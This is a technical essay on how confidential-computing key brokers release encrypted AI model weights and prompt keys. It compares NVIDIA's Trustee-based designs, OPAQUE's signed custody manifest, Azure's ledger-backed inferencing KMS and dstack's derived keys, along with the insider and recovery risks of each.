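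With AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, the signing key belongs to the chip maker, and the provider can't sign a false report without it. This is an improvement, but *SoK* still lists both the provider and the chip maker among the parties a customer must trust on all three clouds. One reason is that the processor may measure only the first software to load, while a virtual security chip, often supplied by the provider, records the rest. *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) makes the same objection to NitroTPM and its Google and Microsoft counterparts, and proposes running the virtual chip inside a confidential machine that the customer can verify.

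### Keys held outside the cloud

AWS's External Key Store is a halfway option. The customer keeps a key in a key manager outside AWS, and KMS has to call that manager for every decryption. The customer can cut off future decryptions without AWS's help and keep an independent record of requests.

This is only a partial remedy, because KMS still applies the key policy and handles the unwrapped weight key. If the external manager approves everything that KMS forwards, the policy-edit attack still works. To stop the attack, the manager must apply its own rules, and if those rules depend on attestation, it must also receive and verify the evidence. The owner is then close to running a separate key broker.

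An external manager also adds another way for release to fail. Release can already fail because the provider has an outage or suspends the account, or because an administrator with the necessary permission disables the key. Disabling a key takes effect immediately. Deleting it is worse, because the encrypted weights can become permanently unreadable if no other copy of the weight key exists. Trail of Bits advises a deletion delay long enough for staff to notice and respond. Azure can hold deleted keys for 7 to 90 days, but in some configurations a privileged user can purge them immediately.

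## Release by a broker the model owner controls: NVIDIA's design for customer sites

A model owner that rents servers from AWS or Azure mainly has to worry about someone stealing an administrator's account. When a hospital, bank or government department wants to run the model on its own servers, the model owner must keep the weights from a customer that owns the machines, employs the administrators and controls the building.

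NVIDIA's 2026 reference architectures cover this case, one using virtual machines and the other using Kubernetes, software that runs containerised programs across a cluster of servers. NVIDIA's *Introduction* explains the commercial reasons. When customers use a model through its owner's cloud service, the weights are safe but the customers' data leaves their premises. Handing over the weights keeps the data on site but lets the customer copy the model. NVIDIA presents confidential computing as a way to protect both the weights and the data. Customers could also depend less on services that charge by usage, which would make the cost of heavy use easier to predict.

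### How the threat reverses

A cloud provider that stole a model owner's weights would endanger its whole business. A customer that runs a licensed model on site has more to gain from a copy, because it could keep using the model after the licence ends. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a specialised model that cost millions to train. A customer who received the weights directly could copy them and bypass the owner.

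The customer's administrators also have far more access than an outside thief. kvant.cloud's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), a post by a company that has tested confidential containers on its own cluster, describes attacks such an administrator might try. Reading the server's memory yields only encrypted data. The administrator could ask Kubernetes to open a command line inside the running container, but a policy inside the confidential virtual machine blocks this. Loosening that policy changes the attestation, so the broker withholds the key. Swapping in a container image that copies out memory also fails, because software inside the virtual machine checks the image's signature before starting it.

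These defences work only if the administrator attacks through software. To prevent physical attacks, NVIDIA advises keeping the servers in physically secure data centres. That gives the model owner little protection here, because the customer guards the data centre and can open any server in it. If the owner thinks the customer could extract a chip's signing key and forge attestations, no choice of broker will make the deployment safe.

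The customer's prompts can stay on its premises, but the model owner supplies the software image that reads them, and NVIDIA doesn't claim to protect the customer if that image is malicious. The customer has to rely on auditing the code, or on network rules that stop the image from sending data out.

### What Trustee consists of

NVIDIA's open-source Kubernetes stack uses Trustee, the key broker from the Confidential Containers project. Servers contact its Key Broker Service, which stores each secret under a three-part path. A model's key might be at "acme/weight-key/v3".

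The broker relies on the Attestation Service, which acts as the verifier, and the Reference Value Provider Service. According to NVIDIA, Trustee uses NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service to evaluate GPU evidence by default. With this default, NVIDIA can affect each release even if the model owner runs everything else.

Trustee's policy engine, Open Policy Agent, applies two sets of rules. The attestation policy decides whether a server is in an acceptable state, and the resource policy decides which secrets an acceptable server may have. kvant.cloud notes that the resource policy may release secrets freely during development. A permissive policy left in place after testing could give the weight key to a server that isn't meant to run the model. kvant.cloud also notes that in most deployments, managing reference values takes more effort than writing policy.

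According to Confidential Containers, an administrator can load either of the two policies with the same command-line tool, which uses an administrator's private key. Two people therefore don't have to approve a release, and anyone who steals a key with rights to load both policies can rewrite the rules for releasing the weights.

Trustee can keep secrets in its own storage or fetch them from an external KMS or HSM, which requires login credentials. According to Confidential Containers' *Resource Backends*, Trustee's settings include the password for an HSM session or, for the secret store HashiCorp Vault, an access token. Someone who can read those settings and reach the store may be able to use the keys without going through Trustee's policies. The machine running Trustee therefore needs about as much protection as the key store, even if that store is an HSM.

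### From scheduling to decrypted weights

Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods. In NVIDIA's design, a pod that needs a model's weights gets them as follows.

1. The model owner builds and signs the container image, encrypts the weights and defines the release policy. The encrypted weights can then sit in the customer's storage.

2. The software provider and the customer's operator register the reference values. The operator also prepares the servers and sets their GPUs to confidential mode.

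3. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a suitable server. The pod's specification names a confidential runtime class, which tells Kubernetes to start the pod in a confidential virtual machine rather than as an ordinary container.

4. Kata Containers, the software that creates these virtual machines, starts one for this pod alone. The host hands over the GPU, whose driver runs only inside the virtual machine. The attestation will include a hash of a configuration file called initdata, which can hold Trustee's address, the rules for image signatures and the policy on what the host may ask the virtual machine to do.

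5. The virtual machine downloads the container image and checks its signature.

6. The Confidential Data Hub, a component inside the virtual machine that handles secrets, requests the weight key. The Attestation Agent beside it sends the Key Broker Service fresh evidence from the processor and GPU.

7. If the evidence passes, the Key Broker Service returns a token, which the Attestation Agent uses to ask for the key.

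8. The Key Broker Service applies the resource policy, fetches the key from its store and sends it over a secure channel. The container decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

The customer runs Kubernetes and can start any pod, so the broker has to check that a request comes from the right pod as well as from a genuine confidential machine. Confidential AI reports this problem in a system that puts a whole server, with all its pods, inside one TEE. Two pods on that server produce the same attestation even if they run different containers. If the broker checked only start-up measurements, one pod could fetch another's secrets.

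Giving each pod its own virtual machine makes the problem easier, but the policy still has to check what is inside each one, because many pods can start from the same base virtual machine image and differ only in their containers and initdata. kvant.cloud recommends a policy that accepts only a machine launched with exactly the approved configuration. A policy that checks only the hardware, like Microsoft's first example for AMD machines, would also accept a pod the customer wrote.

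### Who NVIDIA trusts for what

NVIDIA lists what each party in the Kubernetes design controls and what it should never receive. The table leaves out application developers and end users, who get no access to model keys either.

| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, serving code, workload image, model-key policy, approved measurements | Defining the approved workload and protecting the model | The customer's infrastructure, data stores or platform logs |
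| Enterprise data owner | Data-handling rules, approved users, retention | Deciding what data may enter and what operators may log | Unencrypted weights, model keys or model internals |
| Confidential-computing software provider | Runtime, guest image, attestation components, Trustee integration | Correct software, patches and enforcement of key release | Unencrypted weights or customer data, or platform administration, unless a contract says otherwise |
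| Platform operator | Cluster, servers, firmware, network, storage, monitoring | Availability, scheduling, and logs without sensitive data | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier policy, key-release policy, KMS or HSM settings | Correct enforcement and audit | Administration of Kubernetes or the servers, by default |

On a customer's site, the customer is usually both the data owner and the platform operator. The model owner can act as the key-release authority itself or give that role to a contractor. Whoever has that role can obtain the weight key, because they control the policy, the reference values and the key store.

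NVIDIA's exclusion of a compromised key-release administrator therefore matters more than it might seem. Under the rules in the table, the platform operator may not have model keys, but this gives little protection if the same person also administers key release. NVIDIA separates the roles only "by default", and a small customer with two system administrators may combine them for convenience. A model owner should require in the contract that the roles stay separate, and then check who has the passwords for each.

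The table is also unclear about who controls the rules. It lists the model provider as controlling the model-key policy and approved measurements, and the key-release authority as controlling the key-release policy and reference values. This probably means that the model provider sets the rules and the authority enforces them. But if they are different organisations, the authority can enforce different rules, and the model provider needs the audit logs to notice.

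NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires new reference values after updates to firmware, drivers or the host's kernel, before production keys are released to the changed system. So after routine patching, a customer's servers may be unable to get the weight key until the new values are registered. Letting the customer register them by itself would be risky, so the customer should propose the values and the model owner should approve them.

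NVIDIA also asks operators to preserve old measurements so they can undo a failed update. The model owner should store the old measurements but keep them off the active list.

Both sides can stop the service. The platform operator can delete the pod, block the network or refuse to schedule the workload. The model owner can disable the key, which makes the next start fail. One of the tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* confirms this. Emergency access lets the operator restart a server but not obtain the key.

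### Three places for the broker

Trustee doesn't need confidential-computing hardware or a GPU, so it can run almost anywhere. The Confidential Containers project suggests running it on a local server, with a trusted third party or in another enclave. For a model on a customer's site, the main choices are the customer's cluster, a separate on-site machine that the model owner controls, and the model owner's premises.

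| Location | Who can edit the release policy | Network access | Use on an isolated site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's cluster | The appointed administrator, and in practice the customer's cluster administrators | Local connections, plus access to attestation collateral and any remote GPU verifier | Possible with stored collateral and on-site GPU verification |
| Owner-controlled machine on the customer's site | The model owner, unless the customer breaks into the machine | The same, plus a way for the owner to manage the machine | Possible, but the owner has to visit to change the policy |
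| Model owner's premises | The model owner's administrators | A connection from the customer's site whenever a pod needs the key | No |

The broker is easiest to set up in the customer's cluster, but that location protects the weights least. A cluster administrator could replace the broker's program or change its settings without stealing the private key for policy updates. Reading the stored secrets directly may be even simpler. According to Red Hat, whose OpenShift is a commercial version of Kubernetes, Trustee can serve secrets stored as ordinary OpenShift "Secret" objects. A cluster administrator can normally read those without any attestation.

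Red Hat describes a design in which Trustee shares a cluster with the workloads, though it prefers separate clusters. It assumes that the reader fully trusts and controls the cluster that holds Trustee. This is reasonable for a company protecting its own data from a cloud provider, but a model owner can't assume it of a customer's cluster. NVIDIA recommends a separate trusted environment for production and suggests the shared cluster only for development. However, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has a field where operators record whether their broker is inside or outside the cluster, and the model owner should check that entry.

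Running the broker on a separate machine at the customer's site removes the cluster administrators' access, but the customer can still unplug the machine, open it or copy its disk. kvant.cloud says a verifier is only as secure as the place it runs, and the company uses IBM's Hyper Protect, a hardware-isolated environment meant to keep out even the machine's operator. On a customer's site, the model owner needs similar isolation, or at least a tamper-resistant machine, because an ordinary locked server would hold the key in memory that the customer could physically reach.

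An isolated site also has to do without live checks. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* for virtual machines advises storing the GPU's reference measurements there in advance. The broker should withhold the key once these expire, so someone has to keep bringing in new ones. A stored revocation list is a worse problem because it omits any chip certificate the manufacturer revoked after the list was stored. The owner can't withdraw access remotely either. It could have the broker's permission expire every month unless someone renews it, but the customer would then lose the model if the courier was late.

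Putting the broker on the owner's premises avoids most of these problems. The owner's staff control the policy, see every request and can refuse the next one. In NVIDIA's template, the customer's site needs outgoing encrypted connections to the broker and the image registry, and to NVIDIA's collateral service unless it keeps a local copy of the collateral. The broker must accept connections from sites the owner doesn't trust, and an outage at the owner can keep the customer from restarting its pods.

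The customer also takes on a risk, because its network rules must allow the virtual machine to open an encrypted connection to the model owner, and a malicious image could send prompts through it. A key request is small, so the customer could limit the connection to a few kilobytes and close it once the model has started. This wouldn't stop every leak, but it would prevent the image from sending out a day's patient records.

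For a customer with a reliable connection, the owner's premises are the best of the three locations. An owner-controlled machine on site makes sense where regulation or secrecy rules out a connection. The customer's cluster seems suitable only for testing, at least when the weights need protection from the customer.

### What NVIDIA leaves to others

NVIDIA's two architectures handle key release differently. The virtual-machine version uses two products from the security company Fortanix, one to verify attestations and another to store and release keys. NVIDIA says that the model provider should control the model-key policy while the customer controls infrastructure and availability. Fortanix can host the products itself, in which case a third company releases the keys. For production systems that customers manage, NVIDIA calls for choosing a Fortanix-supported topology with Fortanix and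 the customer's security team. The model owner should also be involved in that choice, since a customer that administers the key manager might be able to override the owner's policy.

The Kubernetes version comes as an open-source stack or one based on Red Hat's products. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* for Kubernetes, the open-source stack had its first general release in May 2026, and NVIDIA has validated it for production use in regulated industries. Red Hat still offers the confidential GPU features in its version only as a technology preview.

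The open-source release doesn't include a hardware-backed key vault. NVIDIA's configuration template also leaves the operator to set up an external KMS and high availability for Trustee, and its documentation doesn't cover deploying an attestation service in production. This is practical because companies already have different key stores and security rules. But a deployment can follow NVIDIA's validated software list exactly and still run its broker as a single copy with the keys on a local disk, so NVIDIA's validation gives a model owner little evidence that key release is secure at a particular site.

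### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

The release conditions in these designs are settings in a particular broker. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), that has the model's builder sign them. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that WCM lets builders specify when and where someone may decrypt their weights. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says that "WCM protects the model from the customer," an aim that also fits NVIDIA's customer sites.

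The exchange resembles Trustee's, including the single-use challenge that ties the attestation to one launch of the workload. The processor must always attest, but the GPU must do so only where the conditions require it. If anything fails to match, the broker does not send the key.

Signed conditions could help when the owner doesn't run the broker. If an administrator edited them, the signature would no longer match, and anyone with the builder's public key could detect the change. But this only works if the broker checks the signature, and a customer that can replace the broker's software can remove the check. A signed manifest therefore doesn't make the customer's cluster a safe place for the broker.

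The standard also lets the builder withdraw access if conditions change. As with any broker, refusing further requests doesn't affect a server that already holds the key. The builder could cut off a running model only if the approved workload regularly requested permission and erased the key when it received none. The customer would then need a working connection to the broker while the model runs, not just at start-up.

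OPAQUE tried the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. It also published a developer preview with a Python toolkit and 91 conformance checks, in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. Pogorelec points out that the public demonstration is much more limited than OPAQUE's own trial. The demonstration runs the broker and workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The conformance checks use made-up certificate roots and skip cryptographic verification of GPUs.

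A builder who passes all 91 checks knows that the protocol's logic works as written. The checks don't test whether a real server's memory is isolated, whether its GPU is genuine or whether an administrator can tamper with the broker. The standard also doesn't solve the problem of signing keys being extracted from chips, and OPAQUE cites published research on such physical attacks.

### Splitting the verifier from the broker

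Trustee includes a verifier and a broker, but different organisations can run them. Red Hat describes two combinations. In one, a cloud provider verifies the attestation and the owner's broker releases the key. In the other, the owner's Trustee verifies the attestation and then releases a secret from the cloud provider's vault. Red Hat cautions that using the provider's services opens more routes for attack.

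Separating the verifier from the key broker gives the weights limited protection. A broker that can read the key can send it to anyone, whatever the verifier reports. A false report from the verifier can also lead an honest broker to release the key. Red Hat notes that the company running an outside attestation service, one of its employees, a government or an intruder could falsely certify a TEE. A model owner that replaces its own verifier with an outside service therefore adds another party that can cause a release.

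Requiring approval from both an outside verifier and the owner's own would be better because an attacker would have to deceive both, although a fault in either could block a legitimate release. Splitting the evidence between two services doesn't have the same benefit, because a false approval by either is enough to lose the weights. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, Trustee can pass evidence from specialised hardware to outside services such as NVIDIA's own or Intel Trust Authority. If one service checks the processor and another checks the GPU, a false approval of the processor could send the key to an unprotected machine, and a false approval of the GPU could lead a genuine processor to send decrypted weights to a counterfeit GPU.

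An outside verifier is more useful when the party relying on its result distrusts the service's operator. Cohere's encrypted inference service is an example, though it concerns prompts rather than weight keys. In Cohere's *Security Model*, Intel Trust Authority checks the attestation, and the customer's software checks the result before sending a prompt. Cohere includes itself among the parties that customers don't have to trust, but if it ran the only verifier, it could approve an image that copied their prompts.

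Having Intel verify an Intel TDX machine adds no new company for customers to trust, since they already rely on Intel's hardware, but customers using an AMD machine have to trust Intel as well as AMD. Intel also offers an optional service, Faithful Verification, for checking the attestation service itself.

The build pipeline that produces Cohere's virtual machine image also registers its measurements. Intel Trust Authority independently confirms that the running machine matches them, but Intel doesn't decide which software is safe. Cohere says the pipeline is open source and its builds are reproducible, but someone outside the company still has to rebuild the image and audit the code.

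Cohere's documentation names Intel Trust Authority as its attestation service, and NVIDIA lists it as an option for Trustee. A model owner should still get Intel to commit to how long it will run the service before relying on it. If a hosted verifier shuts down, a broker that fails closed will release no keys until the owner sets up a replacement.

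## A key service that itself runs in a TEE: Azure confidential inferencing

A broker run by the model owner keeps keys away from the customer, but anyone who administers the broker's machine may be able to read them. Running the key service in a TEE should stop administrators from reading the keys too. Microsoft took this approach for Azure confidential inferencing, a hosted service meant to stop even Microsoft from reading customers' prompts. Microsoft's September 2024 post *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* describes the design.

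The KMS in this design holds prompt keys rather than weight keys. Microsoft launched the service as a preview for a single speech-to-text model, Whisper, and it doesn't seem to have grown much since. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, a 2026 slide deck by Azure's chief technology officer, Russinovich, still marks it as a preview, and Microsoft's product overview lists it only for Whisper. The hardware has moved faster. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* announced a technology preview of confidential computing on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72.

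### How a prompt reaches the model

The client encrypts the prompt separately and sends it inside an ordinary web request. An encrypted connection that ends inside the inference TEE would be the simplest way to protect the prompt, but Microsoft considered this impractical for a large service. Its load balancers have to read part of each request to route it, so the connection has to end at the load balancer.

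1. The KMS generates a key pair inside its TEE and publishes the public key. It replaces the pair periodically.
2. The customer's proxy, a program on the customer's own network, fetches the public key along with evidence about it.
3. The proxy encrypts the prompt using Oblivious HTTP, a standard for hiding a request's contents from the machines that relay it. All customers use the same public key, but each encryption includes a fresh random value.
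4. Microsoft's front end and load balancers pass the request on without being able to read it.
5. A gateway program inside a confidential GPU machine receives the request. If the gateway doesn't yet have the matching private key, it gets a signed token from Microsoft Azure Attestation, the verifier that Key Vault also uses, and presents the token to the KMS.
6. The KMS checks the token against the release policy, then encrypts the private key so that only this machine can open it.
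7. The gateway decrypts the prompt, passes it to Whisper and encrypts the transcript for the client.

The release policy covers both hardware and software. One measurement covers every block of the machine's system disk, and another covers the list of allowed containers and their settings. Software inside the virtual machine enforces these limits against the cluster's administrators, as in NVIDIA's Kubernetes design.

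According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview*, the relays also hide the client's identity from the gateway, which can read the prompt but can identify only the relay. The relays can identify the client, but the prompt is encrypted when it passes through them. Microsoft runs both the relays and the gateway, so a customer who wants stronger anonymity can send requests through a proxy outside Azure.

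### What the client checks before encrypting

An attacker who replaces the public key with their own can read the prompt without compromising the KMS. The KMS therefore returns two kinds of evidence with each public key. A hardware attestation shows that the KMS generated the key in its TEE and still manages it there. A receipt ties the key to the current release policy and shows that the policy is on a public ledger, an append-only record that anyone can read. The client should verify both before it encrypts the prompt.

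Howard, Alder and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Consortium Framework*, explain how such receipts work in the software that the KMS appears to use. The service hashes every ledger entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄:

root = H( H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄) )

To prove that the third entry is on the ledger, the service supplies *h*₄, H(*h*₁, *h*₂) and its signature on the root. The client hashes the entry, combines that hash with the two supplied hashes and checks that the result is the signed root. A receipt from a ledger with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes, so clients don't have to download the ledger.

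The client checks only the KMS and relies on it to check the GPU machine that will process the prompt. The machine must provide receipts for its system image and container policy before it gets the private key. This lets Microsoft add machines without involving customers, but a mistake in the KMS can affect every customer.

The customer also has to trust the program that does the checking. Microsoft's *Attested OHTTP Client* is a reference version that customers can compile themselves or run from a ready-made image tagged "latest". With the image, Microsoft supplies the program that checks its own service, and a new version can replace the old one without the customer reviewing it. A customer who doesn't trust Microsoft should build the client from reviewed source code.

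### What a public ledger can and can't do

Microsoft lets its service administrators change the release policy, for example to install an urgent security fix, because it considers prior approval of each update by every user impractical. Instead, Microsoft must record each change on the ledger before deploying it. Outside auditors can obtain a copy of the ledger and check the whole history of release policies.

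This makes a targeted attack hard to hide. To read one hospital's recordings, someone at Microsoft would need an image that copies prompts, and they would have to register it before the KMS gave it a key. The entry would carry a signature identifying who made it. The same policies apply to every customer, so any of them could discover the image.

The ledger can't prevent the first misuse. An administrator could register the image and change the policy, and a machine running the image could have the private key within minutes. The client's checks would all pass because the new policy is current and on the ledger. By the time an auditor noticed, the recordings could already have been stolen. The thief could also decrypt any stored requests that customers had encrypted to the same key before the policy changed. The KMS can reduce this second loss by replacing keys often and erasing the old ones.

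Even late detection depends on someone doing the audit. A ledger entry may contain little more than a hash, from which an auditor can't tell whether a program copies prompts. Reproducible builds let the auditor connect the hash to source code, but Microsoft acknowledges that some OpenAI models use proprietary inference code. For those models, Microsoft may have to show that the code can't leak data by limiting its network and disk access.

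A customer could in principle use the same evidence for some prevention, by having its client accept only a release policy the customer has already reviewed and stop sending prompts whenever the policy changes. The customer would lose the service at every policy update until someone finished the review. This works only if a new policy can't unlock existing keys. Microsoft describes the policy as bound to the key, but doesn't specify what happens to existing keys when an administrator changes the policy.

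Microsoft now has a more direct protection against leaks, the "Virtual Data Diode", which Russinovich ranks above code transparency. It applies attested network rules meant to stop data from leaving "even if the service is compromised". Such rules could block the first misuse, as long as the person who approves a bad image can't also loosen them. Russinovich presents the diode as a general Azure feature rather than as part of confidential inferencing.

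### The Confidential Consortium Framework

The KMS very probably runs on the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), Microsoft's open-source system for services that several parties govern together, though Microsoft doesn't name the software in its post. Microsoft's client contacts the KMS at an Azure Confidential Ledger address, and Howard and colleagues list Azure Confidential Ledger as a CCF service.

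A CCF service consists of several nodes, each with its own TEE. One node, the primary, handles changes and copies them to the others. A change becomes final once a majority of nodes have a signed copy. A service with *n* nodes can therefore survive ⌊(*n* − 1)/2⌋ crashes, or one crash with three nodes and two with five.

The nodes encrypt private data with a shared key, the ledger secret, before writing it to disk. The existing nodes give a new node this secret only if it passes attestation and its software is on a list of approved versions. So the KMS has its own internal key release, with its own reference values to protect. A node that crashes has to rejoin as a new node and can't resume from its disk, because the host could have replaced the files with an older copy.

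CCF separates the operators, who run the machines, from the members, who vote on changes. A member signs a proposal, the others vote, and a program called the constitution determines whether the proposal passes. The default constitution requires approval from more than half of the members. CCF records proposals and votes unencrypted so that outsiders can audit them.

A majority can approve new node software, application code or a different constitution, so it could approve a version of the KMS that exports its keys. The constitution can require more votes for dangerous changes, but this helps only if the members are independent. Microsoft calls the people who change the release policy "service administrators" and doesn't mention outside voters. If the voters are all Microsoft employees, the vote would protect against one rogue administrator but not against Microsoft itself.

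CCF's code has had some independent review. For *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025), which Microsoft commissioned, the security company IOActive spent about seven weeks examining CCF and a software-signing ledger built on it. IOActive judged their security to be robust and found one bug with a security impact. A copying mistake caused a function that checks AMD attestation reports to fill two fields with leftover data instead of their real values. Relying on either field in a release policy could have led to the wrong decision. Microsoft fixed the bug.

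IOActive did not assess the inferencing KMS, and it excluded the hardware and the procedure for starting a new service, which sets up the first users, secrets and code. IOActive warns that someone who starts a service with compromised software and a compromised TEE could later make malicious changes that the ledger records as normal. It recommends a start-up procedure that others can repeat and verify.

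### What guards the keys when the KMS restarts

If one of the three nodes fails, the other two can pass the secrets to a replacement. If all three stop, the ledger secret disappears from memory and only encrypted files remain on disk. A second KMS could store the ledger secret, but then something would have to protect the second KMS when it restarts. To end this regress, the designer has to rely on a chip or on people, or accept that the keys may be lost.

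Hardware sealing relies on a chip, and Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* describes an experimental version for AMD SEV-SNP. The processor derives a key from its own secret, its firmware version, and the measurement and policy of the running software. The node encrypts the ledger secret with this key and saves the result. When the same software restarts on the same processor, it can derive the key again without anyone's help.

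Sealing works well after a power cut but poorly after an update, because changed software gets a different key. It also fails if the cloud restarts the node on another machine. CCF then falls back on its standard method, in which people hold recovery shares.

CCF encrypts the ledger secret with a wrapping key and splits that key into *n* shares, so that any *t* of them can rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. Each share goes to a different member. Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares* explains the members' part in a restart:

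1. The operators start a new node from a copy of the old ledger. The node restores the unencrypted entries, including the record of votes.
2. The members vote on whether to accept the recovered service. Their proposal names both the old and new service certificates, so nobody can apply the vote to a different copy.
3. At least *t* members decrypt their shares with their own private keys and submit them.
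4. The TEE rebuilds the wrapping key and decrypts the ledger. The service can't process new transactions until this finishes.

Recovery shares give people back some of the access that the TEE was supposed to remove. The shares also work outside a TEE, so *t* members who collude and have a copy of the ledger could rebuild the wrapping key on a laptop and read every stored key. With five shares and a threshold of three, any three members can do this, and any three can block recovery by refusing to help or losing their shares. Turnkey's *Disaster recovery* describes a service that also splits keys among people and keeps offline backup shares in several locations. Using several locations makes permanent loss less likely but gives a thief more places to steal shares from.

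Recovery can also undo a security fix. Howard and colleagues note that recovery may lose some final transactions. If administrators removed a vulnerable image from the release policy just before the crash, a KMS that recovered from a slightly older ledger would approve that image again. Microsoft advises operators to compare the surviving copies and use the one with the latest signed entry. Members should also check the restored release policy before they vote. Clients can tell that a recovery happened because the service gets a new certificate.

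CCF has an experimental mode that lets a service recover without operators. The nodes compare ledgers, choose the most recent and reopen the service. If some nodes can't reach each other before a time limit, they may open two services with the same history. If a KMS uses this mode with hardware sealing, two copies of it could end up with the same private keys. Their release policies could then diverge, and an auditor watching one ledger would miss changes on the other. Microsoft recommends a long time limit to make such a split less likely.

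The remaining option is to never save the keys. Google's *Confidential Federated Compute*, a system for analysing data uploaded from users' devices, has a KMS that replicates its keys only in memory. If the KMS restarts, nobody can ever decrypt the uploaded data again. But an attacker can't get the keys by bribing people who hold shares of them or by attacking a sealed copy, since neither exists.

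| Method | Who or what can restore the keys | When it fails | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware sealing | The same software on the same processor | After a software update or a move to another machine | Someone extracts the processor's secret |
| Recovery shares | Any *t* shareholders | When too few shareholders are available or willing | *t* shareholders collude |
| Always-running enclave | Nobody | When every replica stops | An attacker breaks into a running replica |

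Never saving prompt keys seems the best choice. Microsoft promises not to store prompts, so after a restart a client could fetch a new public key and send its recording again. Saving the old private keys would avoid a few failed requests but would also keep captured traffic decryptable. The release policy has to survive a restart, but it isn't secret, so the KMS can store it unencrypted. By contrast, a model owner who kept a weight key in an always-running enclave would need an offline backup of the key or the weights.

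Microsoft can stop the service whatever method it uses, because it runs the KMS, the verifier and the GPU machines. Gateways keep private keys they have already received, so running machines may continue through a short KMS outage, but new machines can't start serving prompts.

### A separate TEE or the inference server's own

The KMS can also run inside the inference TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concluded that RAND's top security levels effectively require this, so that the key never leaves the TEE. Microsoft's *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads*, from November 2026, supports separating them. It warns that a signing service often holds an organisation's most valuable key on the same machine as logging and routing software that never needs it. Keeping keys on an inference server is even riskier, because the server has to run a GPU driver and a large model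 server that processes untrusted files.

Suppose an attacker uploads an audio file that exploits a bug in the model server and takes over the virtual machine. If the KMS is in the same TEE, the attacker can read every key it stores, including any for other models, and may be able to change the release policy. If the KMS is separate, the attacker gets only the keys that this machine has received. Microsoft's design can limit the damage further by giving each part of a service, such as the audio preprocessor and the content filter, its own key. It also runs the model in a container with few privileges, so an attacker who breaks into the model server probably needs a second bug to reach the gateway's private key.

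The advantage is limited for prompts because many GPU machines can hold the same private key, so a break-in at one can expose requests sent to any of them. If each machine made its own key, an attacker who broke into one would get only that machine's traffic. Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* describes both this option and a separate KMS for dstack, a system for running confidential virtual machines.

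Replacing the shared key doesn't necessarily remove the attacker either, because the compromised machine may still pass attestation and receive the next key until an administrator removes the vulnerable image from the policy.

A separate KMS also adds an attestation check between the two TEEs, which in Azure a false token from Microsoft Azure Attestation could defeat.

Running the KMS in a separate TEE is therefore most useful when it holds weight keys or serves several models, since one faulty inference server could otherwise expose all the keys. When the KMS serves a single model and holds only short-lived prompt keys, the inference server already has most of what is in the key store, and a separate KMS mainly makes it easier to run many machines behind one public key.

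## A key service spread over several operators: dstack and EigenAI

In Azure's design, one company still runs the key service, the verifier and the ledger. Spreading the key service over several operators could reduce reliance on that company, but the effect on secrecy depends on whether the designer copies the key or splits it. Copying the key to more machines makes an outage less likely but gives thieves more places to steal it. Splitting the key into shares forces a thief to break into several machines, but several machines must then be working before anyone can use the key.

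Two systems from the blockchain industry illustrate the choice. Phala helped create dstack, which OpenRouter and NEAR AI use for production AI services, according to the dstack project. EigenAI, from EigenLabs, runs language models so that outsiders can check the answers.

### How dstack derives keys

Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, avoid hardware sealing so that an application can move to another machine and still read its data. Their key service, dstack-KMS, runs in its own TEEs and holds one root key, from which it computes all the others:

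application key = KDF(root key, application ID, purpose)

KDF stands for key derivation function, and the purpose might be disk encryption or signing. The output doesn't reveal the root. The function always gives the same output for the same inputs, so the service needs no database of keys, and a replacement server can get the same key as the server that failed. However, application IDs aren't secret, so anyone who obtains the root can compute the keys of every application, including ones not yet deployed.

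An owner can also use these keys to deliver its own secret, as zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) explains. The owner asks the KMS for the application's public key, encrypts the secret with it and leaves the ciphertext on the untrusted host. A server gets the matching private key only after passing attestation. A model owner could send a weight key this way.

Zhou and colleagues define the application ID as a hash of the application's code and configuration. If the ID changed with every update, the new version couldn't read the old version's data, so in the software that zkSecurity reviewed, the ID stays the same after an update. Anyone who can approve an update can therefore give a new program all the old program's keys.

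### Two lists of approved software

dstack can keep its reference values in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. Anyone can read the lists and see each change. According to Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS*, one contract is shared by all applications on a given blockchain. Phala operates it, and it lists the KMS nodes and the approved operating-system images. Each application also has its own contract, whose owner approves configurations and machines.

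A release goes through these steps:

1. The server boots, and its operating system records a hash of the application's configuration file in the attestation. The file covers the containers, the start-up script and settings such as whether the logs are public.
2. The server and a KMS node open an encrypted connection, and each checks the other's attestation.
3. The KMS node reads the contracts. Lit Protocol's *On-Chain KMS*, which describes a live service on Phala's system, gives four conditions: the contracts must list the operating system, the KMS software, the configuration and the machine.
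4. If all four conditions hold, the KMS node derives the application's keys and sends them.

Lit Protocol's signers control the list of approved configurations, while a separate group under Phala's control manages the lists of approved operating systems and KMS software. As Lit Protocol says, this prevents it from changing the rules alone. However, Phala's signers could bypass the configuration list without touching Lit Protocol's contract. The operating system computes the configuration hash, so they could approve a malicious image that reports an approved configuration while running something else. They could also approve a KMS program that exports the root key. Either change would be public, but the application's owner couldn't veto it.

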